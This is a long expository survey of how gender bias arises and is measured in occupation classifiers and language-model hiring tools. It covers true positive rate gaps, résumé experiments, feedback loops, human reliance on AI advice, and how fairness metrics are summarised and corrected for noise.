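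Class imbalance in the dataset doesn't have its usual effect on a prompted model, which isn't trained on the dataset. About 30% of the biographies belong to professors, so fine-tuning makes a model more likely to predict "professor" when a biography is ambiguous. Without fine-tuning, a prompted model will probably give fewer ambiguous biographies that label and be less accurate overall. The loss of accuracy should affect women and men about equally, since the professors are fairly evenly split by gender.

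*Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) tested which pronouns models choose for people in various jobs and found that the choices followed the gender distribution of the US workforce. A hypothetical model might assign "she" a probability of 90% for nurses and 20% for surgeons, and treat the two jobs as equally common. If the rest of a biography favours surgeon by 3 to 1, the probability of nurse would be 60% for a woman and 4% for a man, so the model would classify the woman as a nurse and the man as a surgeon. If the probabilities of "she" were instead 60% for nurses and 50% for surgeons, the probability of nurse would be 29% for the woman and 21% for the man, and the model would classify both as surgeons.

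However, a model's associations between gender and occupation seem to vary with the prompt. In the same study, asking models to complete a sentence gave the closest match to the real workforce, while asking for the names of people in an occupation gave a more even mix of women and men. The method of prompting affected the gender distribution more than the choice of model did. A researcher who measured a model's associations with one kind of prompt could therefore misjudge how it would classify biographies with another.

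Prompting can also help separate the two sources of imbalance. A researcher could give a model the same test biographies before and after fine-tuning it on Bias in Bios. Any gap before fine-tuning can't come from the labelled training set, and any change afterwards must come from fine-tuning. However, the biographies come from Common Crawl, which developers often include in pretraining data, so a model may already have been trained on some of them in full, including the opening sentence that names the job. Memorized answers would especially help with ambiguous biographies, and could make the gap look smaller than it would be for people whose biographies weren't in the pretraining data.

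### A true label or a matched résumé

Much of the recent research on gender and newer models concerns hiring, and it usually measures something other than a TPR gap. A TPR gap reflects errors in predicting people's real occupations, whether those errors arise from pronouns, proxies or differences in the work itself. A matched-résumé test compares the scores a model gives to two résumés that differ only in the stated gender or the first name. The scores can't be checked for accuracy, because nobody knows how well an invented applicant would do the job, but any consistent difference between them must come from the gender cue.

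The matched test is therefore better at showing that a model uses gender, while the TPR gap gives a clearer picture of who loses out in practice. Neither identifies the training data responsible. To find it, researchers have to change the data, as Baksi and colleagues did, but few can afford to pretrain a large model twice.

A third kind of study uses real applications. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) took about 10,000 applications from 2023 and 2024 and removed names and other personal details. Nine language models then scored how well each candidate suited the job, and the researchers counted candidates as selected if they scored at or above the model's median. To compare women and men, they divided the lower selection rate by the higher one. The ratio ranged from 0.850 for DeepSeek R1 to 0.997 for GPT-4o,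 which selected 68.4% of the women and 68.2% of the men. Llama 4 Maverick selected 51.8% of the women and 55.8% of the men, a ratio of 0.928.

These ratios don't measure gaps in error rates. If 60% of the female applicants and 50% of the male ones were suitable, a model that made no mistakes would have a ratio of 0.83 and no TPR gap. The researchers could have computed TPRs, because they knew which candidates had gone on to an interview, an offer or a job, but they used these outcomes only to measure accuracy. Employers' decisions may be biased, though, so these outcomes are a less reliable label than a person's own occupation. The ratios also pool all the jobs together. The researchers work for Eightfold, which sells a competing hiring model. That model beat the language models on accuracy and on race, but its gender ratio of 0.933 was worse than GPT-4o's.

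### Résumés that models write and then judge

The most detailed test of recent models is *Automating inequality?*, published in PNAS in November 2026. The project began at Bocconi University in Milan. In *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, Elass (May 2024) registered a plan to have language models write and screen 45,000 CVs. The plan was to tell the models that the applicant was a woman or a man, or to tell them nothing about gender.

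The final experiment produced 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026). That is 60 per occupation for each of the six models, if the researchers spread them evenly. Antipov's *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (2026) lists the models as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4, Llama 3.3 70B, Grok 4.1, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2.

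The models' résumés for women mentioned friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which rarely lead to promotion, more often than those for men. A separate classifier, trained on the résumés after names, pronouns and other direct references to gender were removed, was 81% accurate at guessing which gender the model had been given.

De-Arteaga and colleagues predicted gender from scrubbed biographies with at most 68% accuracy, though those texts differ too much from the Bocconi texts for a strict comparison. Gendered wording in real biographies may also reflect differences in the work men and women do. The Bocconi applicants are fictional, and the researchers assigned their genders at random, so every systematic difference in wording must come from the models.

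In the second stage, the models scored the résumés and suggested salaries. Writing S(w, g) for the score of a résumé with wording w and stated gender g, the gap between a woman's résumé and a man's splits into two parts:

S(w_F, F) − S(w_M, M) = [S(w_F, F) − S(w_F, M)] + [S(w_F, M) − S(w_M, M)].

The first bracket is the effect of the gender label, measured by changing the label on an otherwise identical résumé. The second is the effect of the wording. Antipov reports that both contributed. A woman could therefore lose twice, first when a model wrote her résumé and again when a model read it. Combining Antipov's figures with Bot Mutiny's gives these results:

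| Outcome | Women compared with men |
|---|---|
| Score, occupations with under 10% women | About 2.7% lower |
| Score, occupations with over 80% women | Higher by about the same amount |
| Score, all occupations | Almost no difference |
| Chance of passing the first screen, under 10% women | 4.8 percentage points lower |
| Suggested salary, all occupations | 1.6% lower |

A 2.7% difference in score can affect who passes screening, because screening turns scores into a yes or a no and many applicants score close to the cutoff. If scores follow a bell curve and half of the applicants pass, a difference of 0.12 standard deviations between women's and men's average scores separates their pass rates by 4.8 percentage points. The salary difference is about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000, and reaches about $186 in occupations where the real pay gap is especially large.

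The disadvantages ran in opposite directions, so the overall average hid them. Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, comments in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that a model can look fair on average without being fair in any one occupation. He thinks this explains why earlier studies contradicted one another. It could explain some of the disagreement, since studies that sampled different occupations would get different averages.

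The pattern across occupations is consistent with the models having learned the labour market's skew from their pretraining text, but it doesn't prove this because the researchers did not change that text. Male-dominated occupations also differ from female-dominated ones in pay and prestige, and a model might respond to those differences instead. The results also depended on how gender was stated. When a first name replaced the explicit statement, five of the six models still suggested lower salaries for women in occupations with large pay gaps, but GPT 5.4 did the opposite. All the results come from English résumés for the US labour market. The experiment varied gender but not class, so it provides no evidence about socioeconomic groups.

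### Small gaps and gaps in women's favour

Other studies have found that models prefer women. Rozado (2025), in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, gave 22 models a job description and two résumés suited to it, one with a male first name and one with a female first name, and asked which candidate was better. He presented each pair twice, swapping the names the second time, so that differences between the résumés would cancel out. All 22 models chose the candidate with the female name more often. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *JobFair*, found a bias against men, which they call "overdebiasing", when models scored résumés.

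Studies disagree partly because they use different test formats. When a model must choose between two equally good candidates, even a very slight preference decides the outcome, much as choosing a single label amplifies a slight preference in an occupation classifier. When models score one résumé at a time, such a preference can go unnoticed, and the Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* reports that women's and men's scores were close to equal in this format.

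The order of the candidates can matter far more than their gender. In *Fragile preferences*, a study of order effects, GPT-4o-mini chose between a woman and a man. It chose the woman 54.8% of the time, but it chose the candidate in its favoured position 92.8% of the time. If both orders were equally common, these figures imply that it chose the woman about 98% of the time when she was in the favoured position and about 12% of the time when the man was.

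Another explanation is the training that follows pretraining, in which developers use examples and ratings of good answers, partly to stop a model from producing offensive or discriminatory text. In *Hire Me or Not?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) questioned RoBERTa, GPT and Llama models about people's occupations over several rounds. All of the models showed gender stereotypes similar to those of humans, but their preferences differed, and GPT-4o-mini favoured women. The researchers suggest that the later training may fail to remove old biases while adding new ones that run against traditional stereotypes. Because they compared finished models, they could not show that this training caused the difference. A direct test would compare the same model before and after it.

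The findings are easier to reconcile if a preference has two components. Suppose that stating that an applicant is a woman changes her score for occupation y by

g(y) = a + b × (w(y) − 0.5),

where w(y) is the share of women in the occupation. The constant a is a general preference for women or, if negative, for men. The slope b measures how closely the model follows the make-up of the workforce. Later training could raise a without changing b much. This simple model is only an illustration, but several results fit it. In December 2024, Elass, Gauthier and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, presented an earlier version of the Bocconi research in which models discriminated against women overall, and especially in male-dominated occupations. By 2026 the overall difference in scores had almost disappeared, while the pattern across occupations remained. The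 two versions may differ in other ways than the age of the models, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Asking the models to be neutral had little effect on the scores, but asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, SMC España reports. Antipov adds that this happened whatever the occupation.

Only the slope, b, can change which occupation a classifier predicts. A hiring model compares different people for one job, so a general preference for women helps them in every job. A classifier compares different jobs for one person, so the constant, which represents that general preference, adds the same amount to every label's score and leaves their ranking unchanged. The slope raises a woman's score for "nurse" relative to "surgeon" by b times the difference in the two occupations' shares of women. A model that favours women in hiring could therefore still fail to identify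 female surgeons correctly. This assumes that the associations behind hiring scores also influence occupation labels, which is plausible but needs testing on biographies with known occupations.

Retrieval systems rank résumés, without generating text, by how similar a model's representation of each one is to its representation of the job description. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* describes a simulation of this kind in which some systems discriminated substantially by gender and race, most of all against Black men. Training a model to give acceptable answers may affect these rankings less, which could be one reason the results look worse than those from chat models.

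Gaps between groups can arise even without training data that causes them. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) reports on an experiment by researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago. Language models assigned candidates from four invented ethnic groups to jobs and then learned whether each hire had succeeded. All candidates were equally likely to succeed in every job. People who played the same game tended to avoid a group for a job after one bad result, and the models developed such biases even more readily. Pretraining text can't contain stereotypes about invented groups, so the models must have formed them from the feedback. A classifier that labels each biography separately gets no feedback and would not have this problem, but a system that keeps a record of its past decisions could.

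### Photographs of people at work

Image-text models, which learn from captioned pictures, can also classify occupations without a labelled training set. The user supplies phrases such as "a photo of a nurse", and the model picks the phrase whose representation is closest to the picture's. Its training captions can be as skewed as any other text, and the pictures add their own skew if most photographs of nurses show women.

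Meta released FACET, a benchmark for testing such models, in 2023. Annotators labelled the people in its photographs with a job or activity and with their apparent gender presentation, so researchers can compare TPRs between groups as they do for biographies. The gender labels record how a person looks to a stranger, which is less reliable than the pronouns in a biography. Gender is also harder to remove from a photograph than from text, where deleting names and pronouns removes the most obvious cues. But a photograph may show clear evidence of the job, such as a uniform or an operating theatre, which leaves less room for gender to affect the answer.

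## What happens when predictions shape later data

A classifier with unequal true positive rates (TPRs) across groups changes the mix of people in its results. If recruiters or developers use those results, errors in one round can alter the group shares in the next. De-Arteaga and colleagues proved that a single round reduces an under-represented group's share whenever that group has the lower TPR. They also simulated a long-run decline, but the simulation depends on much stronger assumptions. Later experiments with human recruiters and retrained models had mixed results.

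### One round of classification

Let π be a group's share of the people in an occupation, T_g its TPR and T_h the TPR of the other group. By Bayes' theorem, the group's share of the people whom the classifier correctly identifies is

π′ = π T_g / [π T_g + (1 − π) T_h].

Dividing this by the other group's share, 1 − π′, gives the odds:

π′ / (1 − π′) = [π / (1 − π)] × (T_g / T_h).

If T_g is smaller than T_h, the last factor is below 1, so the odds and the group's share both fall, which proves the result. A majority group with a lower TPR would also lose share, but this would reduce the imbalance. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore speak of compounding only when the group is already under-represented.

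In a group of 1,000 surgeons with the same gender split as the test set, 146 are women. At the TPRs given earlier (54.5% for women and 71% for men), the bag-of-words classifier identifies about 80 of the women and 606 of the 854 men. Women's share falls from 14.6% of the whole group to 11.6% of the surgeons identified.

The size of the drop in women's share depends on the ratio of women's TPR to men's, which is 0.77 here. If the TPRs were 15% for women and 31.5% for men, the gap would still be 16.5 points, but the ratio would be 0.48 and women's share would drop to 7.5%. The gap in percentage points alone therefore doesn't determine how far the shares will move.

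De-Arteaga and colleagues connect the result to compounding injustice, an idea from political philosophy. It holds that people have a duty not to harm others through actions that draw on an earlier injustice against them and make it worse. The argument applies to occupation classifiers only where the original imbalance resulted from injustice, such as past discrimination.

### Ten rounds

In the 2019 simulation, the people whom a neural network correctly identifies in one round form the candidate pool for the next. Because TPR gaps rise with a group's share of the occupation, the researchers fitted a straight line to them:

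Gap = β₀ + β₁ π.

The gap is T_g − T_h, so the other group's TPR is T_g − Gap. Substituting this into the formula for a single round gives the update:

π(next) = π T_g / [π T_g + (1 − π)(T_g − Gap)].

The published formula has T_g + Gap in the last bracket, which contradicts the paper's definition of the gap. With the surgeon figures, the formula would give men a true positive rate of 38% and raise women's share to 19.7%. The published simulation shows imbalances growing instead, so the mistake is probably only in the printed formula.

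De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated ten rounds from several starting imbalances, and the under-represented gender became steadily rarer. They plot a range of outcomes because the fitted line predicts only the gap between the two genders' true positive rates (TPRs), not the rates themselves. A gap of −20 points could mean TPRs of 60% and 80% or of 70% and 90%, and each pair reduces the ratio of the under-represented gender to the other by a different amount.

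This example uses the corrected update. It assumes that men's TPR stays at 71% and that the gap is zero when there are equal numbers of men and women and 16.5 points when women make up 14.6%. In the last column, half of each new pool enters by other routes, and women make up their starting share of that half.

| Women's share at the start | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 10 rounds, half by other routes |
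|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 44% | 39% | 28% | 44% |
| 30% | 27% | 14% | 3% | 27% |
| 14.6% | 11.6% | 3.5% | 0.5% | 11.9% |

### How realistic the loop is

The results depend heavily on the pool being closed, as the last column shows. Surgeons also find jobs through colleagues, training programmes and direct applications. If half of them find work in these ways, women's share settles slightly below its starting point.

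The simulation also requires new people, or at least new biographies, in every round. If a recruiter reran the same classifier on the biographies it had already classified correctly, the results would be the same and nobody else would drop out. The decline continues only if the mix of people found in one round carries over to a new set of people, for instance because employers hire from the results and those hires influence who enters the profession.

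Being identified by the classifier also doesn't necessarily lead to being hired. A surgeon whom the classifier misses remains a surgeon and usually still has a job. The recruiter contacts only some of the people in the results and may deliberately choose more of the women. The results also include people whom the classifier wrongly labelled as surgeons, whom the theorem doesn't cover.

Another weakness is that the simulation uses the straight line to predict how one occupation changes over time, although the line describes differences between 28 occupations at one moment. If women became as rare among surgeons as they are among rappers, surgeons might not develop the same gap. The example also goes beyond the data, because women's share of surgeons falls below 10% in the second round and no occupation in the dataset has much less than that. If the ratio of the TPRs instead stayed at 0.77,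 women's share would still fall to 1.2% after ten rounds, so the linear assumption speeds up the decline but doesn't cause it.

The proof is not specific to gender. It would apply equally to people from poorer countries, but the true positive rates available for economic status are too unreliable to use in the formula.

### When people make the final choice

When employers use a classifier in hiring, a person usually makes the final decision. In *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022) tested whether that person corrects the gap or passes it on. They rebuilt the biography dataset and showed online workers eight biographies at a time, four from a target occupation and four from one that classifiers often confuse with it. Each set of four had two women and two men. The workers had to pick the four people in the target occupation,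 either alone or with recommendations from a bag-of-words model, a neural network or a coin flip. The screen looked the same whichever system made the recommendations.

Good advice helped. Workers alone found 61% of the surgeons, compared with 74% with the bag-of-words model and 68% with the neural network. The gender gaps moved less predictably. In this table, a positive number means that women had the higher TPR, in percentage points:

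| Occupation | People alone | Bag of words alone | People with bag of words | Neural network alone | People with neural network | People with random advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney | −2 | −6 | −3 | −4 | −3 | −2 |
| Paralegal | 9 | 23 | 15 | 11 | 3 | 7 |
| Physician | −2 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Surgeon | −6 | −16 | −16 | −7 | −3 | −13 |
| Professor | 2 | −6 | −3 | −4 | −3 | 0 |
| Teacher | 10 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

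The average gap, ignoring direction, was 5 points for people alone, 8 for people using the bag-of-words model and 2 for people using the neural network. Peng and colleagues conclude that the bag-of-words model passed its bias on and the neural network reduced human bias. They describe the neural network as unbiased, although its own gaps for paralegals, physicians and surgeons were statistically significant.

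The surgeon results are weaker evidence that people pass on a classifier's gap than the paralegal results are. For surgeons, random advice, which had no significant gap of its own, was followed by a gap of 13 points, nearly as large as the one with the bag-of-words model. Each figure is based on about 400 women and 400 men, so the margin of error is roughly 7 points. Random advice did not widen the gap for paralegals.

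Under the single-round formula, these TPRs imply that if women were 14.6% of surgeons, they would be 13.4% of the surgeons people found without a model, 12.1% of those found with the bag-of-words model and 14.1% of those found with the neural network. This assumes that the gaps would be the same in a pool with few women. In an earlier experiment, *What You See Is What You Get?* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) found that showing people equal numbers of women and men corrected their bias in some professions but had no effect in others.

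Workers followed the bag-of-words model more readily even when it was wrong. On the surgeon task, they accepted 81% of its wrong recommendations, 65% of the neural network's and 56% of the random ones. Peng and colleagues suggest that a simple model's choices make more intuitive sense to people. Alternatively, the model may have made mistakes on biographies whose wording would have misled the workers anyway. The researchers found that people working alone agreed with the two models about equally often, but they compared agreement across all the biographies, not just those the models got wrong.

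*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) examines whether explanations help people catch such mistakes. In the study, 600 people were asked to tell professors from teachers in 14 biographies. Everyone received the same AI recommendations, and all the wrong ones followed stereotypes: three of the four female professors were labeled as teachers, while all three male professors were labeled correctly. One group saw no explanation, another saw highlighted words related to the job, and a third saw highlighted words related to gender.

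Without explanations, people mislabelled 41.3% of the female professors and 21.9% of the male ones. The recommendations alone would have mislabelled 75% of the women and none of the men, so human judgement reduced the gap from 75 points to about 19, partly by adding errors about men. Highlighting gendered words halved the remaining gap to 9.7 points by shifting errors from women to men, while highlighting job-related words widened it. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups of participants, at 57% to 59%. People who saw gendered words highlighted became more willing to overrule a recommendation that labelled a woman a teacher, whether or not she was one.

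People can also adopt a bias from AI advice that they would not otherwise show. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen résumés with simulated AI advice that was biased by race. HR Dive reports that participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often without AI, but matched the advice's preferences when it was moderately biased. When the advice was severely biased, their choices were only slightly less biased than the advice. The experiment measured preferences between candidates, so it doesn't give a gap in true positive rates (TPR).

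### Training on a model's own labels

A classifier can also affect later data even when it isn't used for hiring. Suppose a website uses one to label new profiles by occupation, and a developer later trains another classifier on those profiles and labels. If the first classifier labeled a female surgeon as a physician, her profile becomes a training example of a physician for the second.

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, analyse a version of this in which each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the current model, then trains a new model on everything so far. Suppose that each model exaggerates the bias in its training data by δ percentage points. In the long run, the model supplies k/(m + k) of the labels. If b is the bias that the loop has added to the data, it settles where

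b = [k / (m + k)] × (b + δ),

and solving this gives a total bias in the predictions, beyond the original data, of

b + δ = [(m + k) / m] × δ.

Taori and Hashimoto prove that this is an upper limit if δ doesn't grow with the dataset. When people supply half of the new labels, the total is at most twice δ, and when they supply a fifth, it is at most five times δ. The total therefore need not become extreme as long as people keep adding labels.

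Forcing a model to choose a single label, as discussed earlier, is one source of δ. In one example, two thirds of the female health workers in a set of pictures are nurses and one third are doctors, with nothing to tell them apart. Assigning labels at random in these proportions, instead of calling everyone a nurse, would keep the skew constant but reduce accuracy from 67% to 56%.

Their experiments show both outcomes. When a model classified pictures of objects and animals, half of which showed dogs, its share of "dog" predictions rose by less than one percentage point over 90 rounds. In photographs of activities that more often show women, women made up about 70% of the people in the data and 90% in the first model's predictions. After 16 rounds, the predicted share was 97% when the model supplied four fifths of the new labels and 95% when it supplied half. Most of the amplification came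 from the first model, before any feedback. Like the earlier cooking figures, these numbers don't transfer directly to occupation classifiers.

### Training on biographies that a model wrote

Language models can generate the biographies as well as the labels. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 real biographies, balanced by occupation but not by gender. The model then wrote new biographies and trained on them, for five rounds. It either continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography or wrote a whole one after seeing three real examples. One version of the experiment kept training the same model across rounds, and the other restarted each round's training from an earlier model.

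To measure the gap, the researchers gave each model about 19,600 real biographies and asked it to choose between the true occupation and one fixed alternative, such as nurse or physician. Guessing would be right half the time. The RMS gap between women and men, in percentage points, was:

| Round | Real text only | Continued openings, same model | Three examples, same model | Continued openings, fresh start | Three examples, fresh start |
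|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 12.4 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 12.6 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 18.3 | 19.7 |
| 5 | – | 19.4 | 13.5 | 17.9 | 18.9 |

The gap widened in all four settings with synthetic text, though in one it later shrank. It did not widen when the model kept training on real text, so repeated training alone doesn't explain the increase. In the setting where the gap shrank, accuracy had also fallen from 80% to 72%. A model that is getting worse at telling occupations apart will tend to have smaller gaps, so the decrease was not much of an improvement.

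Proskurina and colleagues argue that fairness deteriorates before the model's general abilities do. The best support comes from the fresh-start versions, whose scores on a broad knowledge test fell only from 42% to 39% and 37% while the gap grew by about five points. The researchers also cite improved perplexity, but they measured it on each round's own training text. A model can easily predict its own writing, so the improvement is little evidence of the model's quality.

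When the same model kept training on continued openings, the gap grew in the direction of the existing skew for some occupations but not for others. Women's lead among nurses grew from 9 to 43 points, and men's lead among attorneys grew from 21 to 49. The gap for surgeons, whom the model had to distinguish from dentists, shrank from 4 points in men's favour to almost nothing. Among filmmakers, most of whom are men, women's lead grew from 3 to 29 points. The gap for physicians went from 5 points to 44 and then to 12 in consecutive rounds, so differences of a few points between rounds may well be chance.

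This loop also works differently from the 2019 simulation. The opening of a real biography often contains a pronoun, so the model could do little to change how many women each occupation had. The gap probably widened because the model worded the rest of the biography differently for women and men, much as the models in the Bocconi experiment did with résumés.

A model that chooses the gender of the people in the biographies it writes could also change each gender's share of the training data, and would not necessarily reinforce the original skew. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* found that OLMo 3, an open language model, assumed that people were women more often than US employment figures would suggest, except in heavily male-dominated occupations. Each training stage after pretraining strengthened the tendency to assume a woman. Biographies from such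 a model would probably raise women's share of the training data in many occupations but do little in those where women are rarest.

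## How the gap is measured and where measurements mislead

A classifier with 28 occupations has 56 true positive rates (TPRs) when researchers compare women with men, and 112 when they also split each gender into two economic groups. To compare models, researchers combine these rates into one number, and how they combine them can change which model looks fairer. The rates can also mislead when a group has few people in an occupation, when the test set has an unusual mix of people, or when the group labels are wrong.

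### From a table of rates to one number

In *Fair Enough*, Han and colleagues break the calculation into two steps: combine the groups within each occupation, then combine the occupations. Both steps can use the generalised mean,

M_p(v₁, ..., vₙ) = [(v₁^p + ... + vₙ^p) / n]^(1/p).

Setting p to 1 gives the ordinary average, and setting it to 2 gives the root mean square (RMS). As p rises, large values count for more, and the result approaches the largest value. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the smallest.

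The values can be gaps, ratios or the TPRs themselves. Here are two invented models, with TPRs in per cent and gaps in percentage points:

| Occupation | Model A, women / men | Gap | Model B, women / men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 80 / 68 | 12 | 90 / 88 | 2 |
| Surgeon | 60 / 72 | 12 | 66 / 92 | 26 |
| Professor | 70 / 82 | 12 | 90 / 92 | 2 |
| Teacher | 75 / 63 | 12 | 84 / 80 | 4 |

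| Summary | Model A | Model B | Fairer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gap (p = 1) | 12.0 | 8.5 | B |
| RMS gap (p = 2) | 12.0 | 13.2 | A |
| Largest gap | 12 | 26 | A |
| Lowest TPR | 60 | 66 | B |

Model B recognises more people than model A in all eight cells, yet A scores better on both the RMS gap and the largest gap. The ranking flips at a p of about 1.7, and nothing about the models justifies choosing the RMS value of 2. The RMS gap suits someone who thinks one gap of 26 points is worse than several small ones. The lowest TPR suits someone who cares most about the worst-off group, an idea that Han and colleagues trace to the philosopher John Rawls.

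Papers also differ in scale. For two groups, adding up each group's distance from the occupation's overall TPR gives the full TPR gap, while averaging the distances gives half of it. The same classifier could therefore have a gap of 20 points in one paper and 10 in another. Han and colleagues recommend that researchers state and explain both steps. They also suggest publishing a confusion matrix for each group, which counts people by true and predicted occupation. Readers could compute any of these summaries from the matrices, which would contain 3,136 counts for four groups and 28 occupations.

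### What each error rate detects

TPR is only one of the rates that researchers compare. For nurses, the main options are:

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | Share of nurses whom the classifier labels nurses | People wrongly labelled nurses |
| False positive rate | Share of people in other jobs whom it labels nurses | Nurses it misses |
| Precision | Share of the people it labels nurses who are nurses | Nurses it misses |
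| Worst-group accuracy | Accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy | Every other group |

Orgad and Belinkov (2022) suggest in *Choose Your Lenses* that a user of a system that filters CVs might accept a gap in false positive rates more readily than a gap in true positive rates (TPR), because a TPR gap means that the system overlooks qualified people of one gender more often.

Gaps in false positive rate look tiny because the rate is divided by the number of people outside an occupation, which is nearly everyone. For one BERT classifier, Chen and colleagues report an RMS gap of 7.5 percentage points in true positive rate and 0.13 points in false positive rate. The test set has about 500 female surgeons and about 45,000 women who are not surgeons, so a 7.5-point gap in true positive rate amounts to 38 women, and a 0.13-point gap in false positive rate amounts to 58.

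A developer can't improve worst-group accuracy by making the classifier worse for everyone else. However, a small group may have the lowest accuracy only because its test examples happened to be hard.

Precision depends on how common the occupation is in each group. If q is the share of a group's members who are nurses, then

precision = q × TPR / [q × TPR + (1 − q) × FPR],

where FPR is the false positive rate. In Bias in Bios, about 9% of the women and 0.8% of the men are nurses. Suppose that a classifier has a TPR of 85% and a false positive rate of 0.5% for both genders, which satisfies equal opportunity and equalised odds. When it labels a woman a nurse, it is right 94% of the time. When it labels a man a nurse, it is right only 58% of the time. Chen and colleagues cite a general theorem to this effect: for yes-or-no predictions, no method can equalise several of the common measures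 at once unless the outcome is equally common in both groups. (Perfect classifiers are an exception.)

Equal opportunity is the wrong criterion when wrongly adding people to an occupation matters as much as missing people who belong in it. An epidemiologist estimating exposure to welding fumes needs to avoid counting office workers as welders. A statistical agency may care mainly about totals, such as the number of injured female janitors, in which the two kinds of error can cancel out.

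The criterion of equal true positive rates also fails when the "true" labels are biased, as employers' past decisions may be. Equal rates then mean only that a model reproduces those decisions equally well for women and men.

### Changing the test set

Orgad and Belinkov trained one classifier on Bias in Bios, using the language model RoBERTa, and tested it on the original test set and two versions with equal numbers of women and men in every occupation. They balanced one version by repeating biographies of the rarer gender in each occupation, and the other by discarding some biographies of the more common gender.

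| Measure | Original | Repeating | Discarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of TPR gap with share of women | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Correlation of false positive gap with share of women | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Correlation of precision gap with share of women | 0.71 | −0.80 | −0.89 |
| Sufficiency | 1.94 | 0.74 | 9.15 |

The true positive rate (TPR) results barely changed, because each TPR is calculated only from people in one group and one occupation. The precision gap in female-dominated jobs reversed, with precision higher for women than for men on the original test set but lower on the balanced ones.

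The precision formula explains the reversal. Suppose that the classifier recognises 85% of female nurses and 75% of male ones, and wrongly labels 1% of other women and 0.2% of other men as nurses. With the original shares of nurses, precision is 89% for women and 75% for men. If nurses instead make up 5% of each gender, precision is 82% for women and 95% for men. Precision for men rises because the balanced test set has many more male nurses for the same classifier to get right.

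Sufficiency measures how much a person's true occupation still depends on gender among people with the same predicted occupation, with zero as the ideal. Balancing the data by repeating biographies lowered this measure, while balancing it by discarding biographies raised it almost fivefold, so the choice of method can change whether balancing appears to help. Discarding biographies leaves far fewer people in the test set, so random noise may account for part of the increase.

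Orgad and Belinkov recommend balanced test sets, which seem reasonable for studying what a model has learned. But a recruiter who wants to know how often the label "nurse" will be right needs a test set with the same mix of people as the pool being searched.

### Noise in small cells

Each TPR is an estimate from a limited number of people. For surgeons, the bag-of-words classifier's gap of 16.5 points is based on about 500 women and 2,900 men. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 12 to 21 points, so the gap is clearly real but its size is uncertain.

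Measured true positive rates (TPRs) are much less reliable when an occupation has few people from a group. The labelled training data include about two female rappers from poorer countries, so a test set in the same proportions would have about one. With one person, the measured TPR can only be 0% or 100%. If the classifier recognises 70% of rappers in every group, the measured rate for this group will be off by 42 percentage points on average.

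These errors don't cancel out in a summary measure, because a gap counts as unfairness whichever group it favours. The test set would have about 63, 13, 8 and 1 rappers in the four groups. If the true TPR were 70% in every group, chance alone would make the groups' distances from the overall TPR add up to about 66 points. Even if the other 27 occupations had no measured gap, the RMS over occupations would be 12 points, and Han and colleagues' fairness score would be 88% instead of 100%.

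Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that all the common summaries they examined overstate differences in this way. For the variance of the rates across K groups, they derive the exact size of the error:

expected variance = true variance + (1/K) Σ σ_k²,

where σ_k² is the sampling variance of group k's rate. For a TPR measured on n people, a researcher can estimate it as TPR × (1 − TPR) / n. The correction is to subtract the average of these estimates, and to report zero if the result is negative. The same idea works for the RMS gap between women and men, by subtracting both groups' sampling variances from each squared gap.

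Sampling noise inflates the measured gender gap only slightly. The gap for rappers is probably the noisiest, because the test set includes only about 34 women in that occupation, and chance alone would typically produce a gap of 8 points. Even if every occupation were that noisy, the RMS gap of 20.3 points that Ravfogel and colleagues found would still be more than 18 after correction. Noise matters more when researchers add economic status to the analysis or compare two models with small gaps.

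Confidence intervals for a summary need a further correction. The usual method, the bootstrap, repeatedly draws people at random from each group, with replacement, and recalculates the summary each time. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. But the original rates already contain noise, and redrawing adds about the same amount again. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract both layers. They tested this on simulated data with 5,000 people in 100 groups, counting how often a 95% interval contained the true variance:

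| Simulated groups | No correction | One layer | Both layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes, equal true rates | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal sizes, equal true rates | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal sizes, unequal true rates | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal sizes, unequal true rates | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the groups truly had equal rates, the uncorrected interval never included zero. Lum and colleagues then applied both methods to a model that predicts high incomes from US census data. The uncorrected intervals showed clear differences in true positive rate by race and by age, while the corrected ones included zero. The rates could still differ, since the smallest groups have too few people to tell.

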